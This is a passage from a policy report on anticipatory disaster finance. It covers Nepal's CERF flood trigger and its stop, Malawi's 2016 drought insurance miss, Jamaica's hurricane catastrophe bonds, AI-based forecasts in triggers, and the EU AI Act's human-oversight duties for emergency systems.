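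The frameworks cover floods, droughts, storms and cholera outbreaks severe enough to be expected only once every three to five years. In an average year CERF should therefore pay between a fifth and a third of what it has promised, or $25 million to $42 million. It paid $38 million in the first ten and a half months of 2025. Because only some frameworks trigger in an average year, CERF can promise more than it holds in cash, but it could run short in a year when many trigger together.

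### The flood of October 2022

Nepal's framework covers parts of two river basins, the Karnali in the west and the Koshi in the east. Its trigger has two stages. The readiness trigger is reached when the seven-day forecast from the Global Flood Awareness System (GloFAS), a European service, gives a 70 percent chance of a river flow expected about once every two years. Agencies may then spend around 3 percent of the money on preparations.

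The action trigger releases the rest. It requires a flood bulletin from Nepal's Department of Hydrology and Meteorology, plus either a 70 percent chance of the same flow in the three-day GloFAS forecast or a river already above the government's danger level.

The Centre for Humanitarian Data's *Triggering Anticipatory Action for Floods in Nepal* explains how its team chose these thresholds. The team compared old forecasts with recorded water levels and counted how many false alerts and missed events each threshold would have produced. At Chisapani, the station for the Karnali, no past forecast had reached the readiness threshold four to seven days ahead. The team therefore expected that the action trigger might come first, leaving no time to prepare.

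In October 2022 both stages worked in order:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| September 26 | GloFAS first signals possible flooding in two weeks |
| October 2 | Readiness trigger reached; CERF sends agencies $3.2 million, of which they use $90,000 to issue warnings and move supplies |
| October 7 | Action trigger reached; agencies may spend the rest |
| October 9 | The Karnali peaks above the danger level |
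| About two weeks after the flood | Cash and other aid begin to reach people |

The World Food Programme (WFP) paid 12,275 households. *How Can Anticipatory Action Reach Scale and Sustainability?* (Scott, 2023), a study for the Centre for Disaster Protection, found that the payments arrived much faster than the usual wait of at least two months. But they came after the flood, and Scott thought it unlikely that the worst effects were still to come two weeks later. The agencies needed about two weeks, but the forecast gave them two days between the action trigger and the flood's peak.

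Some of those involved blamed delays on a major festival, when staff at banks and aid agencies were on leave. Financial rules also caused delays. Transfers from New York to Kathmandu and on to local organizations could take more than a week. Some agencies did as little as possible after the readiness trigger to avoid spending money on an activation that might never happen.

Agencies planning cash payments told Scott that they needed 15 to 20 percent of the money at the readiness stage, mainly to check lists of recipients. For the western basin, this would have been $480,000 to $640,000. If three in ten readiness triggers were false alarms, the extra spending would waste at most $117,000 to $165,000 per trigger on average. The checked lists would still be useful for the next flood, and the waste seems a modest price for a chance to pay people before the water arrives.

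### What the stop can catch

The designers did not fully trust the forecasts, so they let the Resident Coordinator's Office, which coordinates the UN agencies in Nepal, pause an activation even after the river and the forecasts had met every condition. Some of the people Scott interviewed put the accuracy of local forecasts at about 30 percent, while the government's forecasters claimed about 65 percent for forecasts made two days ahead.

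The office paused an activation once in 2022, when the trigger reached its threshold but several people suspected a false alert. It first consulted WFP, the government's forecasters and CERF. The water receded after two hours, and the small flood that followed affected only one of the municipalities in the plan. CERF had set aside enough money for only one activation, so going ahead would have sent most of it to places that stayed dry and left nothing for a serious flood later.

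An official can use evidence that the model lacks. Scott's interviewees mentioned how hard the ground was, whether an embankment had broken or been repaired, how much sediment had built up and where other aid was already going. Somebody in the area can learn these things with a phone call, but none of the trigger's forecasts included them.

When cash takes two weeks to reach people, a pause of a few hours for checking also barely delays it, so *l* in the review-step formula is close to zero. *F* is large because the money can be spent only once. If agencies learned to pay within two days, the same pause would use up a noticeable part of the decision window.

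Whether the stop does more good than harm depends on how often the official stops a correct activation. In an illustrative case, three in ten activations are wrong and she catches 80 percent of them. Each time she stops one, the money remains available, but it helps people in the basin only if another severe flood comes before the framework expires. If checking costs no time, the stop is worthwhile when the chance of another such flood is above these levels:

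| Correct activations that the official stops | Chance of another severe flood must exceed |
|---|---|
| 5% | 13% |
| 15% | 30% |
| 30% | 47% |

A flood that comes every three to five years has a 20 to 33 percent chance of happening in any given year. With a year left in the framework, an official who can stop the trigger therefore improves the scheme if they are careful but makes it worse if they are nervous. In the framework's last weeks, paying on a doubtful forecast may be better for people in the basin than holding the money back. CERF might disagree, since it could use unspent money in another country.

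Scott interviewed 25 people and found a strong consensus that the stop was necessary, with some wanting more discretion. But 14 of them worked for UN agencies in Nepal, and none were local officials or people from flooded households, so the consensus shows that the people running the scheme wanted the stop. One successful use is also not enough to show how reliably the office would judge the next doubtful forecast.

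The choice of official was sensible because the Resident Coordinator's Office receives no CERF money and so gains nothing when an activation goes ahead. But the office was less independent than it could have been, because it lacked core staff at the time and relied on WFP, which stood to receive the largest share of the payout, for help with information. The pause went against WFP's immediate financial interest, which is reassuring, but a future official should have her own access to the gauges and forecasts.

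### The second activation

After 2022 the partners delayed the cash payments. Under OCHA's *Addendum to the 2022 Anticipatory Action Framework for Floods in Nepal* (2023), WFP was to pay people 11 to 61 hours after a flood's impact, based on rapid monitoring, instead of directly after the action trigger. The partners gave up the aim of paying before the flood, but staff could see who had been flooded before they sent the money.

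The framework activated again in September 2024, in the Koshi basin. WFP's *Anticipatory Action Activation Nepal* reports that government forecasters warned of a very high flood risk on September 28 and that the river and forecasts met the trigger on September 29, with flooding to follow. By then, disaster had already struck elsewhere in Nepal. CERF reports that floods and landslides on September 27 and 28 hit 21 of the country's 77 districts, and that the disaster killed 250 people.

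CERF released $3.4 million. WFP gave cash to 23,550 people, at about $113 per household, but other help came late. Between October and December, the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) handed out bags for protecting stored food. Agencies had to recheck the list of recipients after local governments raised concerns about it, and festivals interrupted the work, as they had in 2022. The festival season comes every autumn, so agencies could arrange cover before the monsoon. At the government's request, FAO also changed its project to give vegetable seeds to farmers whose fields had flooded.

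WFP's *Coordinated Anticipatory Action for Flood Emergency in Nepal 2024* (2025) presents a survey of 885 households that received help. Water had entered the homes of 68 percent of all these households and 90 percent of those WFP assisted, which suggests that most of the money went to people who needed it. However, if WFP followed its new rule, it made its choice when it could already see the water, so the figure is weak evidence of the forecast's accuracy. About a third of the households had received no early warning.

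The Nepal Red Cross runs a smaller scheme with its own preset triggers on three rivers. In 2024, forecasts reached the thresholds on two of them, the Babai and the West Rapti, and Anticipation Hub (2024) reports that the Red Cross helped about 5,400 people. Separate triggers let the Red Cross help along two rivers without spending on the third. CERF's plan treats all the municipalities in a basin together. Some of Scott's interviewees were frustrated that they could not help when a serious flood struck just outside the covered area.

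The Red Cross also prepares more before a forecast arrives. Nearly two-thirds of its plan's budget of about 200,000 Swiss francs was for stocking supplies and staying ready, according to the IFRC, the international Red Cross and Red Crescent federation. CERF allowed about 3 percent for this, and only after the readiness trigger. Bags already in a warehouse can reach a village in two days, but preparing this way for 80,000 people would be expensive.

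### Three trade-offs in a trigger

In *Managing basis risks effectively*, Thompson and Gibbins (2026) set out the choices a designer has to make. Their mainly conceptual paper for the London School of Economics draws on six interviews and 28 survey responses from people who work on such schemes, which they do not treat as a representative sample.

A forecast usually becomes more reliable as the flood approaches, but less time remains to use it. If a scheme acts when the chance of a flood reaches 75 percent, and the forecast is well calibrated, so that floods follow 75 percent forecasts three times out of four, then at most about a quarter of activations will be wrong. The share will be lower if some forecasts jump past the threshold, for example from 60 to 90 percent. Some wrong activations are therefore expected even when the scheme is working properly. Thompson and Gibbins dislike the term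 "false alarm" because it implies a malfunction.

An official who can stop activations also has to accept that a quarter of them will be wrong. If she stops them for that reason alone, she will mostly stop correct ones. She needs information that the forecast did not take into account, such as a gauge showing that the river has begun to fall.

Thompson and Gibbins distinguish this kind of error from a worse one. Both are forms of *basis risk*, the risk that a scheme acts when it should not or fails to act when it should. In Type I, the forecast gave fair odds and the less likely outcome happened. In Type II, the odds were wrong, so a forecast of 75 percent might come true only half the time. The rule needs to change if the forecast is badly calibrated, but not because of an unlucky activation.

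The two are very hard to tell apart by experience. A trigger reached every three to five years takes 12 to 20 years to produce four activations. Even a forecast perfectly calibrated at 75 percent would have a 26 percent chance of being wrong in two or more of the four. Designers therefore need to test the forecast against decades of old records, which Nepal largely lacked.

A trigger that combines soil, snow, rain and river data may be more accurate, but fewer people will understand it. One practitioner told Thompson and Gibbins that after a failure "the forecast and the trigger get blamed because people don't understand it." People in Nepal wanted a trigger that was easy to explain, also covered landslides and earthquakes, worked nationwide and gave more notice. Scott found that they had given little thought to how these wishes conflict.

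A person or committee can respond to circumstances nobody foresaw, while a fixed rule treats similar forecasts alike and is usually faster. Nepal mostly uses a fixed rule, with some discretion at the end.

### Committees, fixed triggers and insurers

The Start Fund, run by a network of aid organizations, relies much more on discretion. A committee of practitioners decides whether to release money for each alert. It has acted on an expected disease outbreak in Madagascar and an expected surge of people crossing the border in Costa Rica, neither of which would be easy to write into a trigger. Thompson and Gibbins note that the committee's members rotate and its decisions are transparent, which helps hold it accountable. They also warn that committees can be slow and inconsistent, and that groups have biases of their own.

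Hurricane Melissa offers a rough comparison of the two approaches. In October 2025 it struck Haiti, Cuba and Jamaica within days, and CERF gave $4 million to each:

| Country | Arrangement | When CERF acted | Storm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haiti | Preset trigger | October 21 | Flooding came days later |
| Cuba | Preset trigger | October 24, within four minutes | Landfall on October 29 |
| Jamaica | No framework | After landfall | Landfall on October 28 |

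UN analysts had warned on October 23, five days ahead, that Melissa would be a historic storm for Jamaica, but no rule released money in response. CERF says the warning still saved several days compared with its normal process. In Cuba, WFP and four other UN agencies could begin supplying food, tents and water tanks before the storm. However, CERF's dates are for decisions, and in Nepal the cash arrived about two weeks after the decision.

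In Cuba, having an agreement at all mattered more than how fast the money was allocated. An official who spent four hours checking the forecast would have used about 3 percent of the five days before landfall. There was plenty of time to let her stop the payment, as in Nepal, provided the money went out by default if she did nothing.

Discretion can also work in advance when there is more time. In May 2025, CERF released money for South Sudan without a formal trigger because forecasts pointed to record flooding between July and September. People had weeks to discuss the forecast, and agencies still moved supplies before the roads flooded.

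Schemes that want reinsurance must use preset triggers, as Thompson and Gibbins explain. Reinsurers, the companies that insure insurers and other large funds, need to calculate how often they will pay, and they can't if a committee decides each payout. The Start Network has moved some of its work into a second fund, Start Ready, which uses preset triggers and can buy reinsurance against a year of payouts that would empty it. CERF has engaged a broker to explore similar cover.

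A stop should be easier to insure than a positive override, which would let an official activate a scheme whose trigger has not been reached. A stop can only reduce what the insurer pays, while an override could let the official spend more of the insurer's money. CERF could avoid this problem by paying for overrides from its own funds and insuring only the activations that happen when the trigger is reached.

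Even when a contract fixes the threshold for a payout, someone still has to decide which measurement counts. Mexico had a catastrophe bond, a kind of insurance sold to investors, that paid according to a hurricane's central air pressure. It paid nothing after Hurricane Odile in 2014 and a reduced amount after Hurricane Patricia in 2015. In both cases, measurements by a private storm chaser significantly influenced the official pressure estimate. One US forecaster said he had avoided learning the terms of such bonds so that money would not affect his reading of the data.

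### When the forecast comes from AI

Nepal's 2022 trigger used GloFAS, which simulates rivers from weather forecasts, and did not depend on a machine-learning model, but newer triggers may. Nigeria's flood framework activates if GloFAS predicts a flow of at least 3,132 cubic meters per second at one point on the Benue River, or if Google's flood model predicts 1,195 at another. CERF released $5 million in September 2025 after the GloFAS forecast crossed its threshold.

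AI can also influence a trigger less visibly. Haiti's trigger uses forecasts from the US National Hurricane Center, whose staff now consult Google DeepMind's cyclone model. An official in Haiti would not be able to tell how much the model had influenced a forecast.

An official will find it harder to judge when to stop the trigger if few people can explain the model behind it. She can't find out which assumption produced a surprising forecast, so she has to compare the forecast with something independent. That is roughly what happened in Nepal, where the government's forecasters had declined to share their models with the CERF team. The office could see that the water was going down without understanding those models, so a river gauge may be more useful to an overseer than an explanation of the AI.

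Explanations matter more to the people who write the rule. They need to know whether the test floods were also in the model's training data, since that would make the model look better than it is. They also need to know when the developers change the model, because a threshold chosen for one version may be too high or too low for the next. Thompson and Gibbins advise against building "black box" models into critical systems. That advice seems too strict if the model gives much better warnings and outsiders can test its record, but it is sound if the owner allows neither inspection nor testing.

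Designers can limit their dependence on any one model by combining several, and the way they combine them decides which errors they get. Suppose that two forecasts each catch 70 percent of floods and each raise a false alert in 10 percent of seasons without one. If their errors are independent, the results are:

| Rule | Floods caught | Seasons with a false alert |
|---|---|---|
| Act if either forecast signals a flood, as in Nigeria | 91% | 19% |
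| Act only if both do | 49% | 1% |

Real forecasts often rely on the same weather data, so their errors overlap and the difference would be smaller. Nepal's rule is closer to the second row because it always requires the government's bulletin. That requirement already guards against false alerts, and the official's power to stop the trigger adds to this protection, but nothing in the rule protects against a missed event.

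### Deciding in advance or on the day

Santoro, who teaches business ethics at Santa Clara University, argues in *If human oversight fails, how can we build AI systems that don't?* that people rely too much on overrides. He writes that "late-stage human intervention is not a reliable safeguard" because it is often slow, inconsistent and subject to the biases the system was meant to avoid. He says a system's designers should settle its trade-offs in advance and answer for them. He adds that if a clue is systematic enough to guide an experienced person, designers should build it into the model.

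In Nepal, the water receded two hours after it crossed the threshold in 2022, so a rule that required the river to stay above its danger level for three hours might have prevented that activation without an official having to step in. Haiti's framework also uses a fixed rule, in its case for missed events. If the forecasts fail to reach the first trigger, a second trigger activates when satellites measure more than 70 mm of rain and winds exceed 50 knots. Both rules would work during a festival or when an office is short of staff.

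Other clues are harder to turn into rules. A repaired embankment might halve the risk to a village or make no difference, and a few floods are not enough to work out which. Nobody can list in advance every fact that might matter. Review Nepal's *A Drop in the Ocean* (2026) describes how an ice-and-rock avalanche sent a flood down Nepal's Bhotekoshi and Trishuli rivers in August 2026. A trigger based on heavy flow caused by rain would not have predicted it. The UN's climate loss and damage fund set aside $20 million for Nepal nearly two months later, according to Reuters' *Nepal to get $20m from climate fund after deadly August flood* (2026).

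A positive override could help with floods that the trigger misses, but it is riskier than a stop. Scott's interviewees worried that politicians would influence the decision, that more frequent activations would exhaust the money, and that people would conclude the trigger was unreliable. They thought clear protocols could manage these risks by specifying who may override the trigger, when, on what information and after consulting whom. A protocol could also name a deputy for holidays, require a short written reason, and limit any pause to a few hours, after which the money would go out. Valencia's officials had authority to send an alert but no deadline for using it. A separate reserve for overrides would keep them from using up the money for the next flood.

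The choice of official is now partly up to Nepal's government. PreventionWeb's *National Anticipatory Action Framework 2026* (2026) reports that the country's disaster authority leads and coordinates anticipatory action under a new national framework. Anticipation Hub's *Nepal endorses its national anticipatory action framework* describes a year of consultation involving 15 ministries and departments. Government leadership could bring in better local information, and most people Scott interviewed wanted it. It could also change the purpose of a stop or an override. Officials in Kathmandu were more interested than the UN in helping after medium-sized floods, and they opposed handing out cash before a disaster. Those are legitimate policy choices, and the government can write them into the trigger and the list of approved activities before the monsoon. An official who used a stop to block cash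 payments during a flood would reopen that debate when others had no time to respond.

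## Malawi's drought insurance and the model that missed the drought

The UN official in Nepal could stop a payment but not order one. Malawi needed the power to order one in 2016, when a drought left millions of people short of food. The software behind the country's drought insurance estimated that only about 20,000 people were affected, too few for a payout, and changing that result took seven months.

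### How the policy worked

African Risk Capacity (ARC) is an African Union agency whose affiliated company sells drought insurance to governments. Malawi paid a premium of $4.7 million for the 2015–16 growing season and could receive at most $30 million. According to *The wrong model for resilience* (Reeves, 2017), a report for the charity ActionAid, ARC would pay only if a drought affected more than 1.39 million people and the cost of helping them passed $58.58 million (about $42 a person).

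ARC's software, Africa RiskView, produced these figures in four steps:

1. It estimated rainfall from satellite data.
2. It compared the rain with the water that a reference crop, in this case maize, needs over its growing period.
3. It used data on how vulnerable people are to drought to turn any shortfall into a number of people affected.
4. It converted that number into a cost. If the cost passed the threshold, Malawi would receive a share of the excess.

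These are fixed formulas, not machine learning. A group of Malawian officials chose the settings, including the maize's growing period, with ARC's help.

### Two counts of the same season

The rains came late, with long dry spells and unusual heat. Halfway through the season, the software estimated that the drought had affected millions of people. e-Pact's *Independent Evaluation of the African Risk Capacity (ARC)* (2017), which the British government commissioned, gives the estimate as 2 million in one passage and 4 million in another, both above the threshold. After several weeks of heavy rain, the final estimate fell to 20,594.

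In May 2016, a national committee that works with UN agencies and charities estimated that 6.5 million people would need food aid before the end of March 2017. The committee counted everyone who would go short of food, including people still suffering from the previous year's floods and poor harvest, while the software was meant to isolate the effect of the current drought. But this difference can hardly explain why the committee's figure was more than 300 times the software's. The software also placed all the affected people in two central districts, whereas the committee's field studies found the worst hunger in the south.

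### How the review unfolded

The officials who worked with ARC in Malawi could see that crops had failed, and in April they refused to sign the end-of-season report.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| April 2016 | Officials refuse to sign; the president declares a state of emergency |
| April–May | ARC and Malawian officials visit three districts and find that the software's results don't match conditions there |
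| May | A researcher hired by ARC studies five districts |
| August–September | The researcher surveys farmers across the country |
| November 14 | ARC announces a payout of about $8.1 million |
| January 2017 | The money reaches Malawi |
| March 2017 | The treasury passes it to the account that will spend it |

ARC hired the researcher within a week of the first field visits, but it confirmed to Reeves that it had no set process for reviewing a payout decision. Accounts of what happened next differ. A senior Malawian official said ARC's secretariat refused a review, so the government had to appeal to the board. ARC said there was no negotiation, only an agreement to correct the crop assumed in the model. In September, however, a newspaper quoted the finance minister as saying the two sides had agreed on $4 million, about half the eventual payout, which suggests some bargaining.

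The correction concerned the maize variety used in the software. African Risk Capacity (2016) explained in its statement on the payout that the software was set up for a variety that grows for 120 to 140 days, while farmers had increasingly switched to one that takes 90. According to Reeves, the faster variety made up about 60 percent of the maize planted. A three-week dry spell struck while this maize was flowering, and the later rain came too late to save it. The software counted that rain as a recovery because the slower variety would still have had weeks to grow.

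Correcting the growing period raised the estimate from 20,594 people to about 2 million. ARC then issued an amended policy, which paid $8.1 million, roughly a third of the estimated cost above the threshold. At the same rate, an estimate of 6.5 million people would have led to the full $30 million payout.

### Whether the maize explains the miss

ARC concluded that its software was sound and that a wrong input had caused the error. e-Pact found that the maize was a significant factor but could not confirm that it was the whole explanation. The researcher's survey had found low yields for both slow and fast varieties, which is hard to reconcile with VOA's account, in which the slow maize survived. About half of the farmers said that heat had directly damaged their crops, and the software did not take temperature into account. Reeves adds that ARC had tried the faster maize in an earlier analysis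 and got a higher number, but it was still too low for a payout.

The growing period clearly needed correcting, but changing one setting until the result looks reasonable doesn't show that the model would detect the next drought. ARC's technical staff seem to have had doubts, since they began looking at how to include temperature and the timing of dry spells.

Someone could have caught the maize error before the harvest failed. The government expected a dry El Niño year, so it advised farmers to plant fast-maturing maize and supplied the seed to about 1.8 million people. Its agriculture staff therefore knew about the fast-maturing maize that the software's settings left out. Some of the officials who chose the settings later said they had consulted too few agricultural workers in the districts. Calling the seed program at planting time might have achieved more than the seven months of review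 did.

### What the delay meant

Malawi had planned to receive any payout in May 2016 and start distributing food by August. WFP had warned that supplies needed to be in place before the November rains cut off remote areas. ARC announced the payout in mid-November, and the money could not be spent until March 2017, the last month covered by the national estimate of hunger.

Women in two districts told ActionAid that some of them had turned to sex work to buy food for their children. We can't say how much of this suffering a prompt payout would have prevented. The $8.1 million payout was 2 percent of the $395 million that the government and its partners gave as the cost of the whole response. At the policy's own cost of $42 a person, the payout would have helped about 190,000 people, a small share of those in need but still a lot of people to leave waiting.

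Once Malawi knew that ARC would pay, WFP took out a loan to expand cash payments to households before the money arrived, and the government agreed to repay the loan from the payout. A firm promise in June could have allowed the same borrowing before the worst months.

The delay also forced Malawi to write its next budget without knowing whether ARC would pay, and as a result it did not renew the policy for 2016–17.

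### Jamaica's bond and two hurricanes

A payout can be missed without anyone making a mistake. In 2024 the World Bank issued a $150 million catastrophe bond for Jamaica. If a severe enough hurricane struck, Jamaica would receive some or all of the investors' money. Otherwise the investors would get it back, and in the meantime they earned seven percentage points more than the US Treasury rate, according to CVF-V20 (2024), a group of climate-vulnerable countries.

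Like Mexico's bond, Jamaica's bond measures a storm's severity by the air pressure at its center, which is generally lower in stronger hurricanes. The contract divides Jamaica and the surrounding sea into 19 boxes, each with its own pressure threshold. The bond pays if a storm's center crosses a box while its pressure is below that box's threshold, regardless of the damage on the ground.

When Hurricane Beryl passed Jamaica in July 2024, the government declared the whole island a disaster area, but Jamaica's IBRD catastrophe bond paid nothing. Artemis, a trade news site, reported a central pressure of 959 millibars near the coast, rising to 965 as the storm weakened. Insurance Insider ILS's *Hurricane Beryl narrowly misses parametric trigger for IBRD cat bond* reports that a slightly lower pressure would have triggered a payout.

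Nobody had the authority to override that result. An outside firm, the calculation agent, only compares the storm's official track and pressure with the grid. The World Bank's insurance agreement with Jamaica has the same terms as the bond. To pay Jamaica anyway, the bank would have had to take money from investors who had not agreed to cover such a storm, or find it elsewhere. Jamaica could respond to Beryl without the bond because it had other money. Its disaster safety net totaled $1.6 billion, according to Fortune (2024).

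Hurricane Melissa met the conditions for a full payout in October 2025. The calculation agent, AIR Worldwide, used pressure and track data from the US National Hurricane Center (World Bank, 2025) and confirmed the $150 million payout nine days after landfall. The actuary Xuan You reports in *Beryl Missed, Melissa Paid* that Jamaica had the money by December. There was little to dispute because the payout rule was rigid, though the same rule had left Jamaica with no payout after Beryl.

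Malawi had a much stronger case than Jamaica for changing the result, because the software had calculated the drought's effect on a crop that many farmers weren't growing. Correcting that gave the government something closer to the cover it had paid for. Nobody disputed the pressure reading after Beryl, so a payout would have given Jamaica cover it had not bought.

### Why insurers resist discretion

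Investors charge for every extra way they can lose money. In May 2026 the World Bank replaced the old bond with one for $200 million. According to the World Bank's *Third Catastrophe Bond for Jamaica* (2026), investors expect to lose an average of 2.48 percent of their money a year and receive a margin of 6.75 percent, about 2.7 times the expected loss. Suppose an official could override the trigger, and this added a 1 percent chance each year of the bond's minimum payout, which is 30 percent of the total. The expected loss would rise by 0.3 percentage points. If investors wanted the same multiple, Jamaica would pay about $1.6 million more a year.

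That might be a fair price for protection against another Beryl. But the calculation assumes investors know how often the official would use the power. They don't, so they would probably charge more or refuse to buy. Thompson and Gibbins observe that schemes run by committees usually rely on public money or grants instead.

Insurers also worry that if governments can negotiate after a refusal, they will contest every refusal. Germany, one of ARC's main funders, said in November 2016 that Malawi's case must not set a precedent for such negotiations. Pressure to negotiate could come from countries like Kenya, which paid ARC $18 million over two years and received nothing. Kenya had droughts in both years, but the number of people affected stayed below the threshold in its policy. Many Kenyan politicians thought the policy should have paid out. An insurer that gave in to such complaints would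 soon have to raise everyone's premiums.

Reeves replies that commercial objections of this kind have little force when the insurance is meant to help poor people. He is right that a government can't cause a drought to collect a payout. But it can influence the official count of hungry people, and that count will attract more political interest if it decides a $30 million payment.

### What a positive override would need

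These objections are strongest against an open-ended power to reconsider. A narrower override, with a protocol like the one suggested for Nepal, could avoid most of them.

Malawi's national assessment counted hunger from causes other than drought, so it was a good reason to open a review but not to pay automatically. A policy could require a review whenever such an assessment is above the threshold and the software's estimate is below it. Field researchers would then check the crops. Neither the insurer nor the government should choose the researchers, and the findings should be public. In Malawi, ARC hired the researcher and did not publish the report.

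Malawian officials could refuse to sign the report, but they had no power to change the result. The contract should name one person to decide whether to change it, and that person should work for neither the government that would receive the money nor the insurer that would pay it.

Malawi needed an answer by about the end of June to distribute food in August. By then the researcher had studied five districts but had not begun the national survey. The decision-maker could have released part of the money based on the early evidence and decided on the rest after the survey.

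**A separate reserve** funded by donors could pay for overrides without changing what investors or other insured countries owe. Reeves notes that ARC had no such fund, although some insurance schemes for farmers do. If an error as large as Malawi's happened once in 20 years, covering it would cost about $400,000 a year, or 9 percent of the premium. If the reserve ran out, the official would have to stop approving overrides, which would also limit how much political pressure could raise the cost.

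### How the schemes handle disputes now

ARC does not appear to have published a formal procedure for disputed results. In 2017, e-Pact found that ARC compared its results with conditions on the ground after each season, but not before deciding whether to pay. ARC also hoped to have outside experts review each country's settings. This would be useful because the review would come before a drought, while there is still time to dispute settings such as those for maize.

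Malawi later bought insurance again. On August 2, 2024, ARC and the African Development Bank presented it with an $11.2 million payout for that year's drought, according to AllAfrica's *African Development Bank Group and African Risk Capacity Group Issue $11.2 Million* (2024). This was about five months earlier in the year than the payment for the 2016 drought. The payout shows that the insurance can pay in time when the software detects a drought, but not what would happen if the software missed another.

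Jamaica's new bond still has no override. Its payout rises from 30 to 100 percent as a storm's pressure falls, so a small difference in pressure between two severe storms changes the payment only slightly. But at the threshold, a tiny difference still determines whether Jamaica gets $60 million or nothing. Thompson and Gibbins recommend payouts that rise gradually and contracts that state how to settle an uncertain measurement. If payouts started near zero instead of at 30 percent, a near miss like Beryl would cost Jamaica much less.

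### What carries over to machine learning

A learned model could easily make the same error as Malawi's drought model. Reeves cites an ARC analysis suggesting that the people who chose the model's settings had concentrated on matching past droughts instead of current farming. Togo's poverty model also became less accurate as its data aged. In both cases, somebody has to check whether people still live and farm as they did when the data were collected.

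A machine-learning model could be harder to correct than Africa RiskView. ARC could change the growing period in Africa RiskView, run the software again and see how much the result changed. A model trained directly on satellite images and past hunger figures might have no setting for maize. Reviewers could learn from field surveys that its estimate was wrong without being able to find out why, so an override that required an explanation might come too late. Even though Africa RiskView used fixed formulas, e-Pact found that most people involved could not follow the model. The Malawian officials who challenged it relied on what they had seen in the fields.

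## What the law requires of human oversight in an emergency

The European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024 and amended in July 2026, sets out the most detailed legal duties of human oversight that apply to emergency services. Its heaviest duties concern "high-risk" AI systems. Some bind the *provider*, usually the company that develops the system, and others bind the *deployer*, the organization that uses it, such as a dispatch center.

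### Which disaster uses count as high-risk

Annex III of the act lists the high-risk uses. One entry covers AI that evaluates and classifies emergency calls, dispatches or prioritizes police, firefighters or medical aid, or triages emergency patients. Another covers decisions about essential benefits made by public authorities or on their behalf. A third covers safety components of critical infrastructure, such as road traffic and the supply of water or electricity, but no entry covers public warnings.

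The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) give examples for each entry. They are a consultation draft, and courts could read the act differently, but they show where many disaster tools would probably fall:

| Use | Probable status | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Listening to emergency calls for signs of a life-threatening condition | High-risk | Helps to classify the call, even if a person decides |
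| Transcribing calls and picking out keywords | Not high-risk | Does not evaluate the call |
| Forecasting floods and fires, or monitoring earthquakes | Not high-risk | Has no link to dispatch |
| Predicting a wildfire's path and recommending where to send crews | High-risk | Influences where responders go |
| Interpreting flood or fire risk in advance, for analysts and a commander to confirm | Exempt | Only prepares a human assessment |
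| Ranking applicants for public income support | High-risk | Affects who gets money and when |
| Linking water levels to the control of locks and road traffic in a flood | High-risk if the state has designated the operator as critical | Directly protects the infrastructure |

A system's risk class depends on what it is for, so a provider cannot avoid the high-risk class just by requiring a person to approve every output. The software in the Copenhagen trial would therefore be high-risk, even though dispatchers were free to ignore it.

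Earthquake and flood alerts to the public appear to fall outside the act's high-risk list, even though one missed alert can harm far more people than one misjudged emergency call. If so, the act's duties to monitor high-risk systems and report serious incidents would not apply to a failure like the one in Türkiye. Fire cameras that flag smoke for staff also seem to fall outside the list, but they would become high-risk if the software itself decided where to send an engine.

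Damage maps are harder to classify. The closest example in the draft is a tool that shows a commander casualties' locations and body temperatures, which is exempt because it presents facts without evaluating them. A damage model does evaluate, since labeling a building "destroyed" is a judgment that can be wrong. A provider that sells its map as a general picture of the damage could probably stay outside the high-risk class. If the software ranked buildings for search teams, it would probably be high-risk, because the Commission counts search and rescue among the emergency services. Two companies could therefore sell much the same model under different descriptions and have very different legal duties.

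A European government that scored aid applicants from their phone records, as Togo did, would be using a high-risk system. It could not claim an exemption, because none applies to systems that profile people. A charity giving away its own money would probably not be covered. The act's preamble excludes software that only carries out rules written by people, so the act would not cover Nepal's flood trigger or, probably, Malawi's drought model.

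### What Article 14 requires of the system

Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can "effectively" oversee them while they are in use. The European Commission's *Article 14* gives the current text, which the July amendments left unchanged. The provider must enable the overseer, "as appropriate and proportionate," to do five things:

- *Understand the system's capacities and limits*, and monitor it well enough to notice faults. Dispatchers in Copenhagen would have needed to know how often the alerts were wrong and whether the software was processing the call in front of them.
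- *Remain aware of automation bias.* A short training course might satisfy this duty. Nobody has to show that the overseer actually resists the bias, and awareness alone may do little against a countdown.
- *Interpret the output correctly.* Supplying a tool for interpretation does not guarantee that people will use it, and the Swedish dispatchers largely ignored their color coding.
- *Disregard, override or reverse the output* in any particular situation. This helps against a false alert but not a missed emergency, which leaves her no output to override.
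- *Stop the system* so that it halts in a safe state. For a dispatch center, that would mean returning to its ordinary procedure, which is safe only if enough staff still know how to follow it.

None of these duties requires a person to approve each output before it takes effect. The act does require this kind of review for one kind of system, remote biometric identification, where two people must normally verify a match before anyone acts on it. It has no similar rule for dispatch, so a human on the loop can be enough.

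Providers can also build some oversight measures into a system before they sell it, such as limits on what it may do alone. These measures count toward compliance, but people must still be able to oversee the system during use. The phrase "as appropriate and proportionate" may allow less oversight when only seconds are available, but courts have not yet had to decide how much less.

### What Article 26 requires of the dispatch center

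*Exploring Article 14 of the EU AI Proposal* (2022) criticized the original draft of the act for putting little emphasis on the responsibilities of human overseers. The final text goes somewhat further. Article 26 requires a deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The deployer must also follow the provider's instructions and monitor the system. If it has reason to think the system presents a risk, it must suspend use and notify the regulator. It must also tell people when the system helps to make decisions about them.

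The article comes closest to a staffing rule with the word "support." It sets no maximum caseload or minimum review time, and it lets deployers organize their own staff.

Deployers must keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months, unless other law sets a different period. Six months may be too short after a disaster. The judge investigating the Valencia flood has extended her inquiry to April 2027, two and a half years after the event. A dispatch center that deleted its logs after six months might be unable to show a judge what its staff had seen.

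Under Article 27, public bodies must also assess a system's effects on fundamental rights before they first use it. The assessment must describe the human oversight and how people can complain, but it doesn't have to include evidence that the oversight works.

### What the emergency derogation suspends

Before selling a high-risk system, a provider must complete a conformity assessment, which checks that the system meets the act's requirements. Article 46 lets a national regulator temporarily authorize a system while that assessment is under way, for exceptional reasons such as public security or the protection of life and health. If there is a specific, substantial and imminent threat to life, a civil protection agency may start using the system without authorization, as long as it requests authorization during or after the use without undue delay. If the regulator refuses, the agency must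 stop using the system immediately and discard the results.

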